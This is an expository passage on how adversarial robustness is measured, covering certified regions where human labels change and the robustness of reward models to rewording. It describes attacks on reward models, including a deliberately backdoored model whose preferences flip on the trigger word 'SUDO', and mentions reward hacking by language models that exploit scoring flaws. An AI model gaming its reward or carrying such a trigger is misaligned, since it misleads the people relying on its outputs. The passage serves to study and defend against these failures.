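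Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. Tests that give a picture the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, were among the strongest predictors at the largest budget. Models that classified these pictures by shape, as people usually do, tended to be more robust. Similarity to the brain's response to natural textures was also a good predictor. These results are plausible, but the study produced 315 correlations from 105 tests and three budgets, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The results still need to be confirmed on a different set of models.

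Hoak and colleagues also arranged the models on a map according to their Brain-Score results. The robust models formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. Hoak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a particular kind of similarity to biological vision leads to robustness. Another explanation is that some of the models were trained against attacks, which could produce both the robustness and the similar Brain-Score results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make models more human-like without training them against attacks, and then measure their robustness.

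VOne networks, an earlier attempt of that kind, begin with a simulation of the brain's primary visual cortex, and their designers reported better resistance to attacks. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven of them because the standard attacks could not compute useful gradients, the directions in which a change most increases the error. Without useful gradients, an attack can fail even when the model is not robust, so the earlier results may have overstated the benefit.

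There is better evidence that training against attacks makes models somewhat more human-like. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments with pictures designed to make an ordinary model and a robust one disagree, in which people tended to agree with the robust model. But people often could not recognise anything in pictures designed to make two robust models disagree. Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator to keep their own pictures recognisable, and the robust models still often disagreed with people.

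## When people change their label inside a certified region

A certificate proves that a model's output stays the same throughout a permitted region, so a better attack can't invalidate it the way it can lower a robust accuracy figure. But the proof covers only the model, and people may change their label somewhere in the same region.

### How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label a picture, g makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value.

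Suppose there are only two classes and f answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then g answers "cat" for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ × z(p),

where z is again the function used to calculate d′. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, z(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. With more than two classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between z for the most common answer and z for the runner-up. If 80% of the copies come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog", R is about 0.53.

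The proof relies on the worst case. Perturbing the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that call 90% of the original copies "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A perturbation of size s lowers this classifier's share of "cat" answers to Φ(z(p) − s/σ), where Φ is the inverse of z. In the example, a perturbation of 0.3 lowers the share to about 75%, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier that meets the 90% condition keeps at least as many "cat" answers, so the proof doesn't depend on how f works.

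Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. If the network labels 900 of 1,000 copies "cat", p is above about 86.6% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.55.

The calculation uses only the noise level and the answers of f. No person looks at the noisy copies or at any altered picture in the region. Researchers use a human label only to check whether g's answer on the original picture is correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still defines a sound certificate as a guarantee that the prediction is stable within a given distance.

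The same formula works for decisions other than class labels. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashing, which recognises altered copies of known pictures. If the system has matched a picture to a known one, no change within the certified radius can undo the match, even a change that would make people say it is a different picture.

People may rarely change their label for an ordinary photograph within the radii researchers can certify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, and 12% at 3. A perturbation of size 1 could change a thousand pixels by only 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, even perturbations from the most effective network had to reach a size of about 9 before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. Certified regions can be much larger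 for MNIST digits than for photographs, relative to the differences between classes.

### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether people's labels change inside certified regions. They took 100 random MNIST test digits and searched for small changes that would turn each one into another digit. For each test digit, they rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match. The search did not use the models under test.

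They then made two kinds of altered digit. For one kind, they limited the number of changed pixels. They grouped the differences between the test digit and its match into clusters, then used a generative network to help choose which clusters to copy, leaving out changes that did not help create the new digit. In the successful examples, they changed 25.9 pixels on average.

For the other kind, they moved every pixel towards the matching digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

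Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people each classify 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of viewers gave the digit the same new label. Viewers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| How the digits were altered | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Automated search, few pixels changed | 55% |
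| Automated search, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated search, each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 88% |

At the same budget of 0.4, a person altering digits by hand in an image editor changed the label more than twice as often as the algorithm did, so an automated search can miss many label changes.

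Tramèr and colleagues then tested the MNIST classifier that has a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. Its certificate comes from a different method than randomised smoothing. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the classifier matched the original test labels 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

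The proof behind the 87% is correct. But the researcher altered randomly chosen test digits within the certified budget, so the 12% also estimates how often the classifier withstands an attacker who can change the true label. With only 50 digits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 24%, still far below 87%.

A budget of 0.4 is very large. It lets an editor dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves little contrast. At 0.5, every digit could become the same grey square. The result is a strong objection to certificates at 0.4, but it doesn't show that certificates at much smaller budgets have the same problem.

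### How a model becomes too robust

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reported that training for robustness can make invariance errors more common, and Tramèr and colleagues later found the same pattern. Among their automatically generated examples with a budget of 0.3 that changed people's labels, an undefended classifier gave the new label for 33%, while a classifier trained against perturbations of that size gave it for none.

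This doesn't make the ordinary classifier better. It reacts to changes that people ignore, and attacks at a budget of 0.3 reduced its robust accuracy to 0%, compared with 92% for the trained classifier. The trained classifier has the opposite problem of ignoring changes that people react to. The comparison also rests on only a few dozen digits.

A model can ignore such important changes and still score well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial example, simplified here to two numbers per picture. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time in the collected dataset but has no reliable connection to the label in general.

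A model that uses only the second number is right on 95% of the dataset. No perturbation below 1 can change the sign of that number, so the model's robust accuracy by the standard formula is also 95%, even at a budget of 0.99. But at that budget an attacker can reverse the first number, which changes the true label but not the model's answer, so the attacker can make the model wrong on every picture.

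Something similar is possible in MNIST because its digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up. For example, the number of bright pixels should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one and remains useful under changes of 0.4 per pixel. Training also never gives the model a contradiction if no two training digits with different labels lie within the perturbation budget of each other.

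More varied training data should weaken such accidental clues. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits as well as perturbing them, the resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Models trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on the same scale, far below the MNIST budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier and found that people's labels can change even within this budget.

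The three team members who labelled these images also marked their confidence as low or high. They later labelled the unaltered versions and were on average 25 percentage points more accurate on those. GPT-4, the fourth labeller, was given only the attacked images, and its answer matched the original label for 44% of them.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule was meant to exclude lucky guesses, and it gave 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. Some of the invalid images, which the team calls "deceptive", clearly showed another class, and others showed nothing recognisable.

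| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The classifier's second figure comes from labelling 7,371 of the 9,273 remaining images correctly. The estimates for people assume that they would also have labelled all 7,371 correctly, which nobody checked. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as upper bounds. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so the human figures don't measure how people would cope with attacks designed to fool people.

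The team had separately fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. The human estimate of 90.46% is close to that prediction, which supports the idea that invalid images set the limit. The match could still be a coincidence, because the human estimate depends on three colleagues and the prediction depends on extrapolation to unlimited, perfect training data.

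This study tested a classifier with attacks rather than certifying it, but the results also matter for certified models. An image within 8/255 of a test picture lies in that picture's permitted region, whichever model the attack targeted. On roughly 280 of the attacked images, most human labellers agreed with the classifier's new label. A model that labels the original test pictures correctly and is certified on them at 8/255 would have to give all of these images their original labels, contradicting the majority of labellers.

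In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised the record robust accuracy on this benchmark to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the internal features of the classifier with 73.71%. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still lists the modified classifier as the most robust model for the standard ℓ∞ budget. Removing the same 727 images would not correct the new figure, because attacks on the modified classifier produce different pictures, which people would have to label.

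### Whether smaller budgets solve the problem

Choosing a smaller budget can solve this problem, but it is hard to know when a budget is small enough. If no change within the budget can alter people's label, a certificate means exactly what its users want it to mean.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* describes a budget of 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and assumes that it never changes the human label, which conflicts with Bartoldson and colleagues' findings. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two pictures attacked at 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. Most people called a house a road, and the audience consistently took a picture of the sea for a mountain, just as the model did. The demonstration was informal, and the short list may have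 pushed people towards the attack's target, but it is another reason not to assume that the human label stays the same at 8/255.

A budget shared by all pictures also has to be small enough for the most fragile one. If a change of 3/255 can make people label one dim, blurry picture differently, the budget must stay below 3/255, even if all the others keep their label up to 20/255.

Training with a small perturbation budget does not prevent invariance errors on larger perturbations. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained with budgets below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended model to keep their original label when perturbations of 0.3 or more changed the label people gave. Those altered digits lie outside the region covered by a certificate at 0.1, so the errors do not invalidate it. But a model with a valid certificate may still have become worse at detecting larger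 changes that alter the label.

### A separate budget for each picture

Setting a separate perturbation budget for each picture keeps one fragile picture from limiting the budget for all the others. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people give picture x a different class. The budget for x should be just below ε*(x).

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* suggests that an image's contrast roughly predicts how large a perturbation is needed to change its apparent class. In the paper's examples, high-contrast images keep their apparent class under large perturbations, while low-contrast images start to look like something else under smaller ones. This is plausible because a fixed change in brightness can erase a faint outline more easily than a sharp one. But the paper supports the pattern only with pictures for readers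 to inspect, and has no labels from a panel of viewers.

Per-image budgets fit well with randomised smoothing, which already produces a separate radius for every image. Measuring ε*(x) is harder, because a better search can always lower the estimate. Without the handmade MNIST digits, for example, the automated search would have left most of the 0.4 regions looking safe.

### Removing the invalid images

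Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This gives a fairer score than counting them all as the model's mistakes, but it has three weaknesses.

The team examined only images counted as wrong, so removing some of them can only raise the model's score. A fair correction would also check the 7,371 answers counted as correct, to find images whose label had changed but whose prediction had not.

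Removing a test picture can also hide a real mistake by the model. An attack usually stops once it has fooled the model, and the picture it finds may be invalid even though another perturbation within the budget would fool the model without changing the human label. Discarding the invalid picture and continuing the attack would be better. This is close to Bartoldson and colleagues' recommendation that attacks should produce only valid images.

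If a picture clearly shows a new class and the model predicts that class, the prediction should count as correct. Counting the roughly 280 deceptive images as correct and removing only the other invalid ones would give the classifier a score of about 80.1%, compared with 79.49%. The difference is small here, but the rule matters more at larger budgets, where more labels change.

None of this fixes a certificate. To remove every doubtful case, researchers would have to find every test picture that people would label differently after some permitted change, and an attack tries only a few of those changes.

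### Training on both kinds of perturbation

A third repair changes how the model learns, because standard adversarial training can teach it wrong labels when the budget is large. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* gives the example of a frog that partly resembles a deer after a change of 16/255, while the model is still trained to answer "frog". In its experiments, increasing the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced one method's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 81% to 65%.

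The proposed alternative, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, treats perturbations that preserve the label differently from those that may change it. It uses ordinary adversarial training for budgets up to 12/255. Above that, it alternates between two steps:

- To make label-preserving examples, the attack carries the LPIPS penalty described in the previous section. The model then learns to give the altered picture the same answer as the original.
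- To make examples whose label may have changed, the attack has no LPIPS penalty. The model learns a blend of its answers to the original picture and to a version with a perturbation at least as large. If the larger change makes the frog look like a deer to the model, training allows it to move towards "deer".

On CIFAR-10, the method gave one network 58.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 56.2% with the best earlier method trained without extra data. Against attacks at 16/255 that tend to preserve the human label, it raised accuracy from 30.9% to 35.3%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 85%.

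People did not label the perturbed pictures in either step. LPIPS scores determine which changes should be harmless, and the model's own answer substitutes for a human answer when a change may not be harmless. Some approximation is unavoidable because a perfect method of separating harmless changes from the rest would amount to a perfect classifier, by Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4.

The fixed limit of 12/255 is harder to defend. Bartoldson and colleagues show that even a weak ten-step attack, the kind used in training at 8/255, made one horse look like it could be a dog. The new method still teaches the model the original label for such pictures when the change is below the limit.

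A model trained this way may also look worse under the standard formula. In a test with a smaller network, removing both special steps raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80.2% to 77.2%. The standard formula counts any change of answer against the model, whether the model is following people's labels or is easier to fool. Only human labels for the attacked pictures could show which is happening.

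### The certificate as a conditional

A model that always agrees with people cannot have a certificate that extends past the nearest picture they label differently, because it would have to change its answer there, and a certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to ε*(x), the distance to that picture. If the radius is larger, a model that labels the original picture correctly must be wrong somewhere in the certified region.

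*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for detectors of unsafe text. It defines a "Human Bound", the largest number of changes within which the oracle's judgement must stay the same, and notes that a detector may be certified for more changes than this. Suppose replacing two words in a dangerous request makes it harmless. The human bound is then at most one word, but a detector certified to keep its answer after any three changes would have to flag the harmless version too.

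What a certificate establishes about correctness is therefore conditional. In the notation used for robust error, with g as the certified model, x as the original picture and O as the oracle:

- The certificate proves that g(x + Δ) = g(x) for every Δ within the radius.
- The test label shows that g(x) = O(x).
- If O(x + Δ) = O(x) for every Δ within the radius, then g(x + Δ) = O(x + Δ) throughout the region.

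The first line comes from the certificate and the second from an ordinary labelled test set. The "if" condition in the third line is a claim about people, so it needs evidence from people.

When people change their label inside a certified region, the certificate and their labels together still show exactly which pictures in it the model gets right. For 87% of the MNIST test digits, the certified classifier is right about every picture within 0.4 that people still read as the original digit, and wrong about every picture they read as a different one. The smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.64. If a search with human viewers found no label change below 2, that would support the claim that the model is right throughout its region. If a later search found one at 0.5, the certificate would prove that the model gets that picture wrong.

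## What counts as an unchanged input for a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would find the response. A response has no class label to preserve, so a robustness claim needs another criterion for which changes should not affect the score, and the obvious criteria give different results even for a typo.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

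Most training data for reward models consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B differ by 1.5, so the formula predicts that people choose A 82% of the time. Training lowers the average of −ln P over the recorded choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, this pair adds 0.20 to the total. If the person chose B, it adds 1.70, and training lowers r_A and raises r_B.

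The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same prediction as any other pair with a difference of 1.5. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the language model so that it writes responses with higher scores. Both methods search for high-scoring text, so they tend to find whatever flaws the reward model has, much as an attack does. If padding raises the score for no good reason, the language model learns to pad its responses, which is an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

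### Same meaning, same score, same ranking

For a reward model, "unchanged" can mean one of three things:

- **Same meaning:** readers take the altered text to say what the original said.
- **Same score:** people find the altered response as good as the original, so its score should not move.
- **Same ranking:** people still prefer the same one of two responses. This is what makes a change preference-preserving.

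Suppose the prompt is "What shape is the Earth?", the better response is "The Earth is round" and the worse one is "The Earth is flat". Someone then makes the same edit to both responses.

| Edit | Same meaning? | Same score? | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks at each end | Yes | No, both look worse | Yes |
| "Earth" misspelt as "Eatrh" | Yes | No, both are slightly worse | Yes |
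| "not" inserted before the last word | No | No | No, "not flat" now beats "not round" |

If an edit changes only one response, preserving that response's meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the ranking. A typo in one of two almost equally good responses may be enough to make people prefer the other, even though the typo doesn't change the meaning. Inserting "not" into only the worse response above reverses its meaning but doesn't change the ranking, because "The Earth is not flat", though true, still doesn't say what shape the Earth is.

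People can prefer one of two responses that mean the same thing, because style is a legitimate part of what they judge. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a child will prefer plain words to technical ones that say the same thing, and a paraphrased limerick is usually no longer a limerick. Such cases are routine for a reward model but rare in most classification tasks. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives a hypothetical exception, a classifier that tells modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label.

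### Twenty-eight ways to alter a benchmark

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, begin by defining robustness as giving similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. They then point out that quotation marks around a response might justify a lower score, so they mainly test the ranking instead. Let r be the reward model, x the prompt, y_w the better response and y_l the worse one, with a tilde for the altered versions. Their criterion is

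1{ r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) } = 1{ r(x̃, ỹ_w) > r(x̃, ỹ_l) }.

The reasoning is that an edit that harms the style of both responses equally should not change their order.

The team applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. Some transformations follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a meaningless web address. Others imitate noise in real use, including typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. A third group targets particular domains, for example by renaming the variables in a Python program.

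Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy on the transformed pairs, often falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In RewardBench's maths problems, the better response always puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, apparently because the models had partly learned to prefer the box.

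A reward model that passes the ranking test can still be unsafe to use for best-of-n selection. Suppose putting a response in quotation marks lowers its score by 3. If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, quoting both lowers their scores to −1.0 and −2.5 and keeps their order. But if only the better response is in quotation marks, it scores −1.0 and ranks below the other, which still scores 0.5. Responses written by a language model often differ in style, so the size of the penalty matters as well as the order. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations hardly affect accuracy but change the scores drastically, and they call their accuracy losses a "lower bound" on the impact of this brittleness.

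### Grounds for assuming that the ranking holds

The ranking criterion assumes that people's own preference survives each transformation. The grounds for this assumption vary widely.

| Transformation | Grounds for treating the better response as still better |
|---|---|
| Swapped maths formats | The correct answer doesn't depend on its format |
| Shortened Python code | The program does the same thing as before |
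| Quotation marks, extra spaces | A template makes the same edit to both responses |
| Typos | Earlier research on how well people read misspelt words |
| Translation into Spanish and back, speech recognition errors, a deleted word | A similarity score of at least 0.7 |
| Paraphrase | An instruction to a language model, plus manual checks |

The swapped maths formats need no human check, because arithmetic determines the correct answer. In one problem the correct angle is 76° and the worse response says 90°, which is wrong whether or not it is boxed.

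The template argument works well for quotation marks but is weaker for some other edits. One coding transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Because the comments differ, they don't harm both responses equally. Someone who runs the programs will still prefer the one that works, but a reader who only skims them might not. Another transformation encodes the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone who decodes the prompt can recover its meaning, but few people could judge the responses without decoding it.

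The 0.7 threshold applies to a cosine score like the one behind DreamSim, except that the Universal Sentence Encoder computes it for texts. Identical texts score 1, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the two texts' vectors. Deleting "not" from "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" reverses the advice but changes no other word, so the two sentences may well pass the threshold.

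Wu and colleagues concede that they cannot strictly guarantee equivalence for transformations that rely on other models, such as paraphrase, but say that the results look reasonable from "small-scale manual checks". Some of the accuracy lost under these transformations may therefore come from pairs on which people's preferences would also have changed.

### What readers said about reworded sentences

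Earlier research on language classifiers suggests that this share could be large. Many attacks on them replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced a well-known one, TextFooler, and used two judges per task to rate whether each altered sentence was similar to the original.

Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and set an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and another attack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

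The team then tightened TextFooler's filters until the average rating reached about 4. They used a grammar checker and required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences. On three collections of reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Strict filters also reject some harmless swaps, so the drop overstates how many of the original successes were invalid. Still, a classifier looks far more fragile under the original attack than when it is tested only with changes that readers accept.

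The 0.98 threshold is directly comparable with reWordBench's 0.7 only if both come from the same encoder, because different encoders can give the same sentences different similarity scores. But Morris and colleagues at least chose their threshold by asking readers.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested nine word-replacement attacks with 378 participants, who labelled short reviews as positive or negative. Participants rejected the original label for 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the untouched ones, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. Participants separately rated how well each alteration preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and the average was 2.11.

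The attacks differed greatly, as these four show:

| Attack | Original label kept | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |

Readers labelled reviews reworded by BAE little better than by guessing. They gave TextFooler's rewordings the original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews, but TextFooler's rating for preserving meaning falls between "somehow" and "almost". A review can lose much of its content and still be clearly negative. A preference between two responses may depend on the lost details, so a rewording method that passes a sentiment test can still fail for a reward model.

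The task matters even for classifiers. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy dropped to 71.5% on question pairs that TextFooler had altered. The main cause was poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether people kept the original label, so allowing fewer altered words would not have solved the problem. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and replacing a dozen with good synonyms may preserve it.

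Attacks that search for edits that change the model's answer probably produce a higher share of invalid texts, because one way to change the answer is to change what the text says. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that all the attacks it tested sacrificed some of the original sentiment for better attack performance. The edits in reWordBench don't depend on the model under test, so people might reject a smaller share of them than the 28.1% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, but only a test with readers could establish the actual figure.

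### Training a model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues also use paraphrases to make reward models more robust. They start from responses with human ratings, have a language model paraphrase each response, and train the reward model to minimise the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10. If the rating is 4 and the model scores the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 3.0, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 2.5. The disagreement between the two versions therefore counts ten times as much as the equally large error in predicting the human rating.

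This penalty applies whenever a paraphrase's score differs from the original's, although the benchmark tests only whether the ranking stays the same. It therefore penalizes a model for correctly giving a lower score to a paraphrase that reads worse than the original.

| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs, standard training | Original pairs, with penalty | Altered pairs, standard training | Altered pairs, with penalty |
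|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The accuracy gap between original and altered pairs narrowed in all four categories. On Chat Hard, which contains subtler conversations, it fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. But lower accuracy on the original pairs accounts for about half of that improvement, and for all of the improvement on Safety. Accuracy on altered pairs rose in every category except Safety, including under transformations that have little to do with paraphrase.

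Accuracy on the original pairs may be lower because the model stopped exploiting accidents of the benchmark, such as the box around correct answers, which would be an improvement. Or the model may have stopped responding to differences in wording that people care about. Having people compare the original responses with their paraphrases would help distinguish these explanations.

Wu and colleagues instead offer evidence from practical use. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and the responses picked by the model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against those picked by the standard model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the language model that had written the paraphrases, also judged the comparisons. Earlier work found that such judges correlate well with people on dialogue, but this one may treat the same differences in wording as unimportant when judging as it did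 when paraphrasing.

### A rubric in place of readers

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide the attributes of a response into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume the true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes. They avoid relying on paraphrases, partly because a rewrite may accidentally change the content.

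Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, names five causal attributes and rewrites responses to improve or worsen one of them at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The training data also includes pairs of responses attached to an unrelated prompt. These pairs are labeled as ties, since neither response answers the prompt, to teach the reward model to ignore everything except the causal attributes.

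This worked well on benchmarks. In one comparison, accuracy on altered pairs rose from 60.0% with standard training to 72.7%, and accuracy on RewardBench itself rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. (Wu and colleagues had not released their benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description, using different models for paraphrase and translation.)

The labels for these rewrites and ties come from the method's assumptions, and the verification step consists of more prompts to a language model. People might disagree with some of the ties. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France, neither a polite sentence about soup nor three rambling pages about tax answers the question, but they may still prefer the sentence.

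Calling formatting spurious also changes the ground truth from people's choices to a rubric, which in this case a language model wrote. If people prefer a numbered list to a dense paragraph with the same facts, a reward model that shares their preference is wrong by this definition. A rubric could still be a better guide to quality than people's raw choices.

### Rewrites that continue until the preference flips

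*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) writes the human condition into its definition. An alteration counts only if the responses keep their substance and people would still prefer the same one. The paper then tests three kinds of alteration on pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly:

- GPT-4o rewrites the words that most affect the scores, for up to 15 rounds, until the model's preference flips.
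- A warning goes at the end of the better response and an endorsement at the end of the worse one.
- The word "SUDO" goes into the prompt of a reward model that someone has deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when this word appears.

Across four reward models and two datasets, rewriting flipped 28% to 64% of the pairs, and the warnings and endorsements flipped 24% to 99%. The trigger word flipped more than 92% of pairs on both datasets.

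The paper reports no test of whether people's preferences stayed the same. This hardly matters for the trigger word, because both responses are untouched and the added word has nothing to do with their quality. It is less clear that preferences stay the same when a warning is added, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading". An informed reader can ignore the warning when the question is a matter of historical record, but a reader who doesn't know the answer may sensibly take it as evidence. Many people would also think less of advice that ends with such a warning.

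The rewrites have the same selection problem as the earlier word-replacement attacks, because the rewriting continues until the model's answer changes. In a published example about drinking to relax, the better response originally begins neutrally, with "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The rewrite begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice that follows is much the same, but some readers would find the new opening flippant, and tone matters in a reply to someone who may have a drinking problem.

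This example comes from a dataset in which people chose the more harmless of two responses. The four reward models agreed with only 53% to 74% of those choices before any alteration, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. A small change in wording could reverse people's preference in such a pair, just as a small change to an ambiguous drawing can reverse its majority label.

The paper's strongest repair adds a learned correction to each score, trained to restore the original order on altered pairs. This training applies the old label to the new text, as adversarial training does with images. On the same collection, the correction restored the order for 81% to 100% of pairs with warnings and endorsements but only 21% to 65% of rewritten pairs. The paper suggests that rewriting affects internal features more closely tied to "legitimate semantic content". If so, some rewrites may have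 changed something people would also respond to.

### Asking people about both versions

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments to study five features that reward models are suspected of overvaluing: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both.

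For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Online participants judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness pairs concerned language research and needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those. They knew what the study was about, which makes their votes weaker evidence.

| Feature added | People preferred the version with it | Reward models preferred the version with it |
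|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List structure | About 90% | 89.5% |

People preferred the shorter version two to one, plain language almost four to one, and lists about nine to one. Their votes would have split about evenly if the added features had made no difference to them. A reward model that gave both versions the same score would satisfy the penalty used by Wu and colleagues but would mispredict these people's preferences. The result for lists also conflicts with treating formatting as irrelevant to quality.

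Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Part of that disagreement comes from the human judgments, because the three raters agreed with one another on length and sycophancy about as often as they would have by answering at random.

The rewrites changed content as well as style. In one example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds that people should do it for at least 30 minutes a day, so the votes don't isolate the effect of length. They are still a valid standard for the reward models, because the models scored the same pairs of texts that people voted on, and nobody had to assume that the two texts in a pair were equivalent.

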